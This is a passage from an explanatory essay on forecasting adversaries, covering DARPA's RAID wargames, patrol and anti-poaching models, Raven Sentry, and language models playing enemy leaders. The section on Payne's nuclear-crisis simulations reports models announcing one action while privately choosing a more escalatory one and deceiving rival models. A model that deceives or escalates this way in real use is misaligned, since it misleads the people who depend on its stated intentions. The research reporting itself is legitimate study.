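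This works only if deception affects the program and the staff in about the same way, which Kott and Milks called a reasonable assumption. It may hold when Red does not know whether he is facing RAID or a staff, as in the trials. Withholding this information was good experimental practice because it stopped the players from treating the two kinds of game differently, but it also prevented them from looking for tricks that would fool RAID and not a person. An enemy who fought against RAID for months, or captured a copy, could look for such tricks. If he found one that raised the program's error to 400 metres and left the staff's at 180, the earlier comparison would no longer hold.

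Experts may also be a low standard. Joe Moore, a retired colonel who advised the RAID programme, had commanded the force that plays the enemy at the Army's National Training Center. He said in Kott's article that the Blue units training there could rarely predict his force's positions or intent. A program could match officers like these and still be wrong most of the time. A commander needs to know how often it is wrong to decide how much to risk on its predictions.

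On the other hand, the comparison was in one way too demanding of RAID. Commanders below battalion level do not normally have four experts helping them predict the enemy during a street battle, so without RAID most of them would have to do it alone. DARPA could have run a third set of games in which the commander had neither RAID nor the staff. Those games would also have shown whether the staff's predictions helped him.

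Comparison with experts is still a common requirement. *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026), a Department of Defense call for proposals issued in May, asks for a program that calculates approximate equilibria and clearly outperforms expert human planners.

### Who reported the results

Most of the published evidence comes from people who ran or built RAID, including Kott, its manager; Ownby, a contractor; and Milks, who worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin. BEE's developers reported its results themselves.

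DARPA required an independent evaluator, which reduces this problem, since the developers were not supposed to score their own software. Kott and his co-authors also published the individual scores needed to check their statistics and described the weaknesses of their accuracy measure. But they chose which results to publish and how to describe them, and they had reason to want the Army to adopt RAID.

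### What the Army did with RAID

In an early 2007 test, DARPA and the Army connected RAID to parts of the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the Army's main system for handling intelligence, and showed that the connection was technically feasible. Alan Hansen, who ran the laboratory that integrated software into DCGS-A, said the Army wanted to split RAID into services that other programs could call, such as one that estimated where roadside bombs were likely to be.

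RAID's first trial with real soldiers was in August 2007 at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A company commander used it in his vehicle through FBCB2, the Army's system for sharing positions and orders, while the battalion staff used it at headquarters. RAID processed dozens of requests during a typical mission. Kott reported that the soldiers' feedback was encouraging, but his article gives no figures for the predictions' accuracy.

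Waldo Freeman, a retired major general who advised DARPA on RAID, said he had been sceptical at first. After three years he thought RAID was potentially powerful, mostly because it helped commanders under pressure think about the problem. It could do this even if many of its predictions were wrong, although a confident wrong prediction could also stop a commander from thinking.

The Army seemed likely to adopt RAID. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2008) lists a plan to move RAID into DCGS-A that year. Stilman's company won a two-year Army contract to link its part of RAID to FBCB2, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (2007). Another developer, Soar Technologies, had a contract to use RAID to help decide where to send scouts and sensors.

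Stilman's part lasted longest, under the name LG-RAID. According to an unfinished draft of Wikipedia's *Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID)*, 18 government-funded projects had used it by 2021. But these research projects don't show that troops used it regularly. Stevens, Eifert and colleagues acknowledged in *Measuring Training Effectiveness of Lightweight Game-based Constructive Simulation* (2015) that LG-RAID, eleven years after the work began, was still a research effort without a permanent place in the Army's budget.

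Nine recent graduates of the Army's course for captains took part in a test of LG-RAID at Fort Benning. Each had five hours to plan an attack on a city, either with LG-RAID or with traditional tools such as a map board. An instructor graded the plans on a seven-point scale without knowing which tools the officers had used. The average grade was 4.93 with LG-RAID and 4.89 without it.

Stevens and colleagues considered this promising, partly because the LG-RAID group lost about a fifth of its time copying plans into the traditional format. But the test had only nine officers, so the true difference could have been more than a point in either direction. The test also did not measure prediction. Users of this version could enter their own estimate of the enemy's forces and plan, and the program then simulated how the battle might go.

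## Have predictions of adversaries worked in the field?

RAID's opponents were wargamers, who lost nothing if the program predicted their next move. People have also tried to predict the actions of smugglers, poachers, insurgents and computer intruders, who have much more to lose.

### Schedules an attacker can watch

Airport police cannot guard every terminal at once, and a terrorist can spend weeks watching where they go. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues modeled this as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. The attacker may learn how often police guard each terminal, but not where they will be on a particular day.

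A defender can benefit from being watched. In the two-site example, if Blue guarded A just over 20 percent of the time, its expected loss against the publicity-seeking Red would fall from 0.8 to about 0.2. This works only if Red watches long enough to learn the schedule and rarely makes mistakes.

*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes several systems built on this idea. ARMOR started scheduling police patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, using payoffs that safety experts had estimated from the number of lives at risk. Another system has scheduled air marshals since 2009, and the US Coast Guard began using PROTECT for patrol boats in Boston in 2011. In *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) believed PROTECT was the first deployed system to use quantal response,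 a model in which attackers make small errors more often than large ones.

Terrorist attacks are so rare that nobody can check whether these systems predict them. The Los Angeles police seized more guns and drugs after they started using ARMOR, and they kept using it for ten years. The Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in port after it adopted PROTECT, although it had no extra boats. But the models describe terrorists, and less predictable patrols might catch more smugglers even if the models are wrong.

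Fare dodgers on the Los Angeles rail system provided a better test because there were so many of them. The first patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers then wrote software that could replan after an interruption, and compared its game-theoretic patrols with the usual ones over 21 days in 2013. The game-theoretic patrols caught significantly more people. This is good evidence for the schedules, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting the fare dodgers' behaviour.

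### Forecasting poachers

Wildlife parks provide much more data. Rangers in Uganda record where they walk and what they find, mostly wire snares. Researchers divide each park into one-kilometre squares and try to predict which ones poachers will use, based on features such as animal density, rivers, roads and past patrols.

The early models came from game theory. They gave each square a score for its attractiveness to poachers and used a version of quantal response to turn the scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) extended this approach in CAPTURE, a model that also estimated how likely rangers were to miss signs of poaching.

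In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues tested CAPTURE against 40 other models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. INTERCEPT, which performed best, combined five decision trees and included no theory of how poachers reason. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about a square of the park, such as whether it is near a road.

| | Poached squares it flagged, 2014 | Flagged squares that were poached, 2014 | Poached squares it flagged, 2015 | Flagged squares that were poached, 2015 |
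|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 39% | 25% | 63% | 13% |
| INTERCEPT | 45% | 37% | 41% | 63% |
| Flagging every square | 100% | 3% | 100% | 7% |

In 2015, CAPTURE found more of the poached squares, but about seven in eight of its warnings were false. It also took about six hours to run on a computing cluster, so it was impractical for a ranger post.

This result counts against CAPTURE, but not necessarily against quantal response. Kar and colleagues suggested that CAPTURE's fitting procedure had favoured predicting what rangers would find over predicting where poachers would go. Later results also make the underlying formula look better. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several modern methods with logistic regression. Like the part of CAPTURE that predicts attacks, logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a square's features into a probability.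 On a scale where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.367 at Murchison Falls National Park, while a transformer, the type of network used in language models, averaged 0.343. Kong and colleagues' own generative model did best, at 0.411, but it works by refining a linear model's forecast. They had tested it only on past records and had yet to run field pilots.

### The snares nobody finds

Rangers remove only an estimated 10 percent of snares, so a record of "nothing found" may mean they missed one. Suppose poachers use 20 squares near a ranger post and 20 in a remote valley. If rangers detect poaching in half of the squares near the post but a tenth of those in the valley, the records will show ten poached squares near the post and two in the valley. A model trained on these records would partly learn where rangers look, and sending rangers where it predicted poaching would make the bias worse.

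Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018), in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, dealt with this by giving less weight to doubtful negatives. They trained a series of models, each ignoring "nothing found" records from squares where rangers had walked less than a certain distance. They kept every record of a snare, since a snare that rangers found was certainly there.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a square where rangers found poaching above one where they did not, so guessing scores 50 percent. For Murchison Falls in 2016, their method raised the score of an ordinary set of decision trees from 60 to 93 percent. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) later tested an improved version on the same park and year, and the score rose only from 59 to 68 percent. One likely reason is that the 2019 version left out the distance rangers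 walked in each square during the period being predicted, which the earlier model had used. That distance helps predict whether rangers will find a snare, but nobody knows it in advance.

### Sending rangers to check

Kar and colleagues ran the first field test, in which rangers spent a month patrolling two areas that INTERCEPT rated as risky and that they had seldom visited. The rangers made 25 finds, including a poached elephant and a roll of elephant snares, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month. But 19 of the finds were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding trespassing, they made 6 finds, compared with about 2 historically. The test also had no control group, so the rangers might have found as much in other neglected areas.

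Gholami and Ford included a control group in a five-month test that began in the same park in November 2016. Rangers patrolled 5 areas that a newer model rated high-risk and 22 that it rated low-risk, without knowing the ratings. They found snares 15 times in the high-risk areas and 4 times in the low-risk ones. They made more than ten times as many finds per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas.

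The result is weaker than it looks because the finds were concentrated in a few areas. Rangers found snares in two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones. If the ratings had been random, at least two of the five areas with finds would still have been rated high-risk about 22 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in 2017–19 at Murchison Falls and Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and again withheld the ratings. This table combines the two trials in each park.

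| Predicted risk | Murchison: patrolled squares with poaching | Murchison: such squares per 100 km walked | Srepok: patrolled squares with poaching | Srepok: such squares per 100 km patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 8.6 | 33% | 12.0 |
| Medium | 22% | 10.4 | 11% | 3.9 |
| Low | 13% | 5.2 | 0% | 0 |

Xu and colleagues found statistically significant results in both parks when they compared the share of squares with poaching. At Murchison, however, rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk square and 2.5 in each low-risk one, which gave them more chance of finding something in the high-risk squares. The medium-risk group had the most squares with poaching per kilometre walked. That measure slightly understates the result for high-risk squares, because a square counts only once however many snares rangers find in it, but the extra walking probably explains part of the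 difference between high- and low-risk squares.

The Srepok results are the best evidence that these forecasts work. Rangers put similar effort into each risk group and found no poaching in the low-risk areas. They also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with a usual 200 or 300. The model may not account for the whole increase, since the park had more than doubled its ranger force since 2016.

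### What the poaching results say about game theory

These results support Kott and Ownby's argument in one respect. The models that did best in the field learned from what poachers had done rather than calculating what a rational poacher should do. But the field tests checked only whether the forecasts pointed to the right places. None compared patrols based on a forecast with patrols based on an equilibrium.

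Poachers may change their behavior once rangers act on a forecast. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) found that more patrolling in a square reduced poaching there in the next period. Finding illegal activity, which usually meant removing snares, had a stronger effect than walking further. Poachers and rangers seldom meet. Of 89,491 patrol observations at Queen Elizabeth, only 111 were direct sightings of poachers. Poachers probably learn about patrols mainly when their snares disappear, which would explain the stronger effect. They would therefore know much less about the patrol schedule than the attacker in a Stackelberg game.

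The same study found that poaching became more likely in a square after rangers had found illegal activity nearby, and concluded that poachers had moved to neighbouring squares. They may have moved, but a general rise in poaching across the area would produce much the same pattern. If poachers do move, a park that always sends its rangers to the riskiest squares will make its own forecasts wrong. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) therefore combines a learned model of poachers with random patrols that they cannot easily anticipate, an approach that needs both machine learning and game theory.

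### Raven Sentry

In 2019, as American troops left Afghanistan and intelligence became harder to gather there, a small group of US officers began work on Raven Sentry, a program to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who served in the intelligence headquarters in Kabul, described it in a 2024 article in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal.

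Raven Sentry used unclassified information, including weather data, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. It compared this information with records of past attacks, some from the Soviet war of the 1980s. Some insurgents attacked the same places at the same time of year as their predecessors had attacked Soviet forces. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, there was little moonlight and it was not raining.

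By October 2020 Raven Sentry was reportedly 70 percent accurate. *The Economist* explained in 2024 that this meant an attack followed 70 percent of the time when the program gave its highest probability, 80 to 90 percent. Those probabilities were therefore somewhat too high. Spahr considered the program about as good as human analysts and much faster.

The 70 percent figure does not measure how many attacks came without a warning. It is also hard to judge without knowing how often insurgents attacked anyway. If they attacked a typical threatened town in 60 percent of comparable periods, the program added little, but if they did so in 5 percent, it was very good. Acting on a warning can also make a correct forecast look wrong, because insurgents may call off an attack when they see that the garrison is ready.

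The project ended when the United States withdrew in August 2021, less than a year after the program reached that accuracy. The Taliban therefore had little time to learn about it and adapt. Spahr expected future enemies to trick such systems, much as Iraqi insurgents had burned tyres to interfere with the optics on American helicopters.

There is even less public evidence about later military systems. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that the company Rhombus Power had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill unless the company reveals how many other invasions it rated as likely. Israel's best-known military AI systems, used in Gaza, suggest targets rather than forecast what an enemy will do.

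### What an intruder is looking for

Security software produces alerts when it detects something suspicious on a computer network, such as repeated password guesses. A program can try to infer the intruder's goal by matching the alerts to known sequences of attack, as in plan recognition. Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman pointed out in 2001 that such a program also has to infer steps that produced no alert. For instance, someone using an administrator's account from an unfamiliar machine has probably stolen the password, even if no alert recorded the theft.

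Early alerts reveal little about intent, because a spy and an extortionist may break in using the same methods. Researchers also usually test these programs on recorded or simulated attacks, where the intruder cannot react to the defender's predictions.

Decoys can provide better evidence. In 1986 the astronomer Clifford Stoll discovered an intruder searching for military information in the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. Stoll filled an account with invented documents about the US missile-defence programme. The intruder spent so long copying them that the authorities could trace his connection to Hanover in West Germany. He had been selling what he found to the KGB. Stoll had also included an invitation to write in for more documents, and a letter arrived from a stranger in Pittsburgh, which suggested that someone else had received the files.

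A decoy produces few false alarms because honest users have no reason to open it. Suppose 1 in 100 users is an intruder, and a decoy attracts only 30 percent of intruders and 1 in 10,000 honest users. About 97 percent of its alarms would then be right, compared with 15 percent in the earlier example of a deception detector.

The defender can also mislead the intruder. In *Disrupting Adversary Decision Logic*, Pal, Lageman and Soule point out that in a sophisticated attack, the attacker chooses each step after observing how the victim's system responds. By sending false responses, a defender could steer the attacker away from the main objective.

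Decoys may work even when attackers expect them. In 2021, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 130 professional penetration testers attacked a network. Decoys had the greatest effect when the researchers told the attackers that deception was in use. The experiment is closer to RAID's wargames than to Stoll's case because the attackers were hired for it.

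### When the adversary adapts

Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, uses the term adversarial invalidation for a method's loss of usefulness after an opponent has "undermined or counteracted" it. Malware is a common example. Analysts run a suspicious program on an isolated computer to see what it does, so some malware checks for signs of observation and behaves harmlessly if it finds any. Malware writers may also change the next version in case someone has detected the current one. An attacker may make a countermeasure obsolete during the year a defender spends building it.

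A forecast can also become less accurate because conditions change, even if poachers don't adapt to it. Xu and colleagues had up to 18 years of patrol records but trained their models on only the three years before each test, because ranger numbers, prices for illegal goods and the landscape kept changing. A park could tell the two causes apart by making forecasts for some areas without acting on them. If accuracy fell everywhere, conditions had probably changed. If it fell only where rangers followed the forecasts, poachers were probably responding.

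Adaptation cannot defeat Blue's 80–20 mix in the two-site example unless Red finds a third target.

### Predicting a place or a plan

The clearest successes are forecasts of where many people will repeatedly do the same kind of thing. Poachers need animals they can reach on foot, and the insurgents preferred dark, dry nights. Such constraints change slowly and are hard to fake. These forecasts can be useful even when they are often wrong. Rangers found nothing in two thirds of Srepok's high-risk squares, but they still did much better there than elsewhere.

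A commander trying to predict one opponent's plan can't rely on being right on average. He may have only one reserve to place and one battle in which to use it, and his opponent can choose a route because it is unlikely. Neither the poaching tests nor Raven Sentry's record shows that software can predict that choice. RAID came closer, since it forecast the moves of particular teams, but only in wargames and at most two hours ahead.

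Stoll discovered what one intruder wanted by offering him something and seeing whether he took it. The US Navy used a similar trick before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Its codebreakers had read Japanese messages about a target called "AF" but disagreed about where it was. Roque recounts that the Navy used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, to order Midway to report a problem with its water supply by unencrypted radio. A few days later, the codebreakers read a Japanese message saying that AF had a water problem. The Navy had confirmed the target without predicting how a Japanese admiral would think. It still had to assume that the Japanese did not know their code was broken, because otherwise they could have sent that message to mislead the Navy.

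## Can a language model stand in for an enemy commander?

An analyst can ask a language model to answer as an admiral, which seems a more direct way to infer the admiral's plans than the Navy's trick at Midway.

The analyst writes a prompt that contains a role, a dossier on the leader and a description of the situation, then asks what the leader perceives, intends and will do. The model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next, replies in the leader's voice.

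In the two-site example, the analyst might tell the model that it is Red's commander, that A is worth four times as much as B, and that a drone has reported troops at A. Unlike the older methods, a language model doesn't need someone to write down all of Red's payoffs or a library of its plans. It can draw on whatever it learned in training about guerrilla war, the region and the leader's speeches, and it might suggest attacking the bridge that nobody had put in the table.

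The drawback is that nobody can audit the answer in the same way. An officer who doubts the 80 percent threshold in the decoy example can change the payoffs behind it. A language model will give a probability if asked, but that number may not have influenced its choice. The analyst can only check indirectly, for example by running the prompt many times with different values for A and seeing whether the answer changes where it should.

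### A model plays Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

The prompt gave each Russian institution a numerical weight, and gave the largest to Putin's government. It also set a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. If NATO used force, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1. These numbers were only instructions in a prompt, unlike the explicit numbers in an older model, and Wolfe found that the adjustments made no meaningful difference to the model's behaviour.

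When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic oil exports, staged video footage and covert underwater operations. The attachés recognised this as how Russia applies pressure, and they disagreed about how to respond. But the model also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it cited a treaty to justify a "safety zone" that the treaty does not provide for.

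Experts on Russia who reviewed the game thought the model was too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or the kind of personal provocation they associated with Putin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and included little about Putin's personality. A different prompt could have produced a more reckless Russia, which the experts might have found more convincing. The experts could judge only whether the model behaved as they expected Russia to.

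### Comparing models with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a firmer standard of comparison, 214 national-security experts. They formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same crisis. For each simulated team, the model wrote out a discussion among six players and chose from the same list of actions as the experts.

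For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, so these counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the experts.

Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that every player on a team was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed the models' choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, even when prompted to. If descriptions this extreme don't change a model's choices, a dossier on a particular leader is unlikely to make it predict what he will do.

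These models are now old, and later ones may follow a role much better. The experts also played the American side, so the experiment tested how well a model imitates one's colleagues, which should be easier than imitating an enemy.

### Models that forecast each other

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) tested forecasting directly in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival states. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

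The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored each action between −95 and 1,000 and used the scores, which the models could not see, to measure their forecasts.

| Model making the forecast | Average error | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

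The middle column's standard is looser than it appears, because the conventional actions are close together on the scale. Formal protests score 3 and border incursions score 50, so a model that forecast protests would be within 50 points if its opponent sent troops across the border. The figures would also be easier to interpret alongside those for a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

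The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Its actions scoring between 200 and 500, which include nuclear threats and limited nuclear use, exceeded its announcements 70 percent of the time. Its opponents had access to its record over the previous five turns but did not adjust.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it held back until turn 19 of 20. Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of not following through and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini's mistake resembles Israel's in 1973, when earlier Egyptian exercises that had proved harmless led Israel to dismiss preparations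 for a real attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built its reputation for not following through on purpose.

These results show that language models can play deceptively and can sometimes predict each other, but not that a model can predict a human leader. The three models probably learned from much of the same text, which may have helped them predict each other. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

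### Who decides what Red wants?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the training text is a likely cause. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts private.

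The same problem could affect any simulated leader. Much of a model's training text about him will be speeches and statements he made partly to influence his enemies. If he bluffs in public, the model may present the bluff as his real intent, even if he doesn't know the model exists.

League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, they had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. In the first version, each side set its own goals, and the players avoided war. In the second, one side, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out of the crisis. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

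They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so they could not tell which difference mattered. They propose running a single model a few hundred times to separate the two. The wording of some of Payne's scenarios supports their suspicion that the game itself can cause escalation. One told the players that success required "decisive nuclear action".

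If the result depends this much on Red's goal, an analyst who writes the goal into the prompt has already assumed much of what he wanted to find out. Linguistic Geometry had the same limitation, since its users had to enter Red's mission. If the analyst leaves the goal out, a language model will supply one, but he then has to find out whether it came from evidence about this enemy or from the model's general tendencies.

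### The newest results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports a much larger test. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

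When asked questions about escalation five times each, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Even a fairly consistent model, one that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time, would give that answer all five times in only about 44 percent of cases (0.85^5). But a staff that asked such a model only once would get some other answer about one time in seven.

The choice of model mattered too. The Chinese model ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent of its answers on escalation, and GLM, also Chinese, did so in 23 percent. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea, although the situations were otherwise identical. Their answers may reflect a real difference between North Korea and other states, or a stereotype. The test could not show which, because its questions had no correct answers.

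Developers have released stronger models since then, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them. Newer models may stay in a role more reliably and make fewer factual mistakes, but they still cannot extract a leader's private aims from text that does not contain them.

### Who is using simulated leaders?

In January 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The CIA does not appear to have published any test of how well the chatbot predicts the real leaders' behavior.

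In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with the CIA, built a wargaming system called Snow Globe. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team based characters on historical foreign leaders, using public sources such as Wikipedia, and found that the choice of characters could greatly change the course of a game. This differs from what Lamparth and colleagues found, but Brennan and colleagues report only their observations, without a statistical test. A character can also change a game without resembling the leader it is named after.

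The underlying model's tendencies sometimes overrode the character it was assigned. Mistral 7B, a small model the team tried first, often favoured negotiation even when that did not suit its role. Brennan and colleagues consider a model's tendency to invent plausible details an advantage in wargames, because the model has to fill in a fictional world. The same tendency would be dangerous in a forecast of a real leader's behaviour.

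In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese military researchers were using commercial language models, including Baidu's Ernie, to help a military AI anticipate human enemies. In one example, they gave Ernie a description of the forces in Libya in 2011, and it reportedly predicted the US military's next move. But Ernie was developed years after that campaign and its training data probably included accounts of it, so its answer may have come from those accounts.

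Military colleges are also interested in AI wargaming. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 15)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists AI in Marine Corps University's wargaming among its main stories, and *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reports on a conference on the subject at the US Naval War College. Neither report shows that a language model plays Red well. The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament uses a language model only to review games.

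### Does a convincing voice mean anything?

Suppose an Israeli analyst in September 1973 could have questioned a simulated Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president. A model trained on the intelligence reports of the time might well have repeated, in Sadat's voice, Israel's own theory that Egypt was not yet ready for war. The analyst would have found this convincing because he already believed it, and the attack in October would still have surprised him.

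A model's explanations of its choices do not solve this problem. In Wolfe's game, they tended to describe what a move achieved and contained little about why the model chose it over the alternatives. A longer explanation might be more persuasive without being more accurate.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play open-ended wargames as human experts do. She argues that professional wargames are mainly about how people reach decisions, and that human players bring grudges, loyalties and a concern for survival that a model lacks. She adds that people forget things, and that even a well-informed expert knows far less than a language model has read.

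The most important problem for prediction is that a model may use information the enemy commander never had. If an analyst asked a model to play a French general in May 1940, it might guard the Ardennes because its training data describes the German breakthrough there. Developers can try to correct for this. According to a June 2024 report in the *South China Morning Post*, a Chinese military college limited the memory of a virtual commander to imitate human forgetting. But random forgetting would not necessarily remove the particular facts that an enemy lacks.

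Cohen also worries that a model might reveal a game's secrets or break its rules. These are good reasons to be careful about using one, but they have little to do with whether the model's forecasts are accurate.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worked on the experiment with Lamparth. In a podcast, *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), she discussed why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended. League and Dawson's first two games are exceptions, and GPT-5.2 also showed restraint when it had no deadline. The tendency therefore seems to depend on the model and the game, which makes it harder to correct than a constant bias.

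Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that no wargame with language models should inform military plans or policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the game is safe for that use. One of his concerns is that the same kind of model may both choose Red's actions and decide whether they succeed. If such models overestimate what a cyberattack can do, for instance, Red will launch one and the game will count it as a success.

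### What many cheap runs can add

Some practitioners would use language models more modestly, to explore a scenario before human players sit down. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article on a wargaming website, describes the models as able to play a "decent (not perfect) Red cell". Human games are expensive, so a staff may play one only once or twice. With models, the staff can run the scenario thousands of times under different conditions and look at the range of outcomes.

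A language model could help find an enemy plan that nobody has thought of. If the model produces a particular plan in 1 percent of its runs, 300 independent runs have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. The plan has to be possible, which officers can check against a map, but it doesn't have to be the one the real leader would choose. Panda and Reddie object to replacing human players but accept using a model in this way to help people think through an enemy's possible responses.

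Some evidence suggests that people get new ideas this way. In a Snow Globe game with six human players, three quarters of those who answered the survey (which must mean three people out of four) said their AI assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Brennan and colleagues do not report whether any of the suggestions were good.

But extra runs cannot produce a plan that the model never generates. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game. They warn that running a biased model repeatedly gives a precise but wrong answer. Using several different models should help, but less so if they were trained on the same books.

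If Red attacks the northern building in 700 of 1,000 runs, that frequency describes how the model responds to the prompt, and the chance that the real enemy will attack the building may not be 70 percent. The difference matters if a staff uses the runs to decide where to place its reserves, but not if it uses them only to list possible enemy actions.

### What would count as a valid test?

A fair test would ask a model to forecast decisions that a real leader makes after the model's training data ends. Researchers would fix the model, the dossier on the leader and the list of possible decisions in advance, and block access to later news. The model would give each option a probability, and the researchers would wait to see what the leader did. None of the experiments described here ran such a test.

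One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a leader carries out one in ten of his threats. A forecaster who knew only that, and always said 10 percent, would score:

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

A model that had learned too much from the leader's speeches and always predicted a 40 percent chance would score 0.18, which is twice as bad, though it might still sound much more like him.

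The test should therefore compare the role-playing model with a simple forecast based on past frequencies, forecasts from human analysts, and the same model without the role. If a plain request for a forecast works as well as asking the model to speak as the leader, the role-play adds nothing. Researchers could also swap in another leader's dossier. If the forecasts hardly changed, the model would be predicting how leaders in general behave.

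One leader makes few major decisions that outsiders can observe, so researchers would have to combine results from many leaders over several years. By then, the model they tested would be out of date. They could get results sooner by having models predict the moves of human players in new, unpublished wargames, as DARPA did with RAID. That would at least show whether a model can predict particular people, though not whether it can predict the foreign leader a player represents.

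Neither test would show how well a model predicts an enemy who is trying to fool it. To measure that, a test would need to tell some of the human players which model was predicting them and give them time to practise against it. DARPA's Kallisti programme, which aims to model an adversary's beliefs, would need the same kind of test whether or not its teams use language models.
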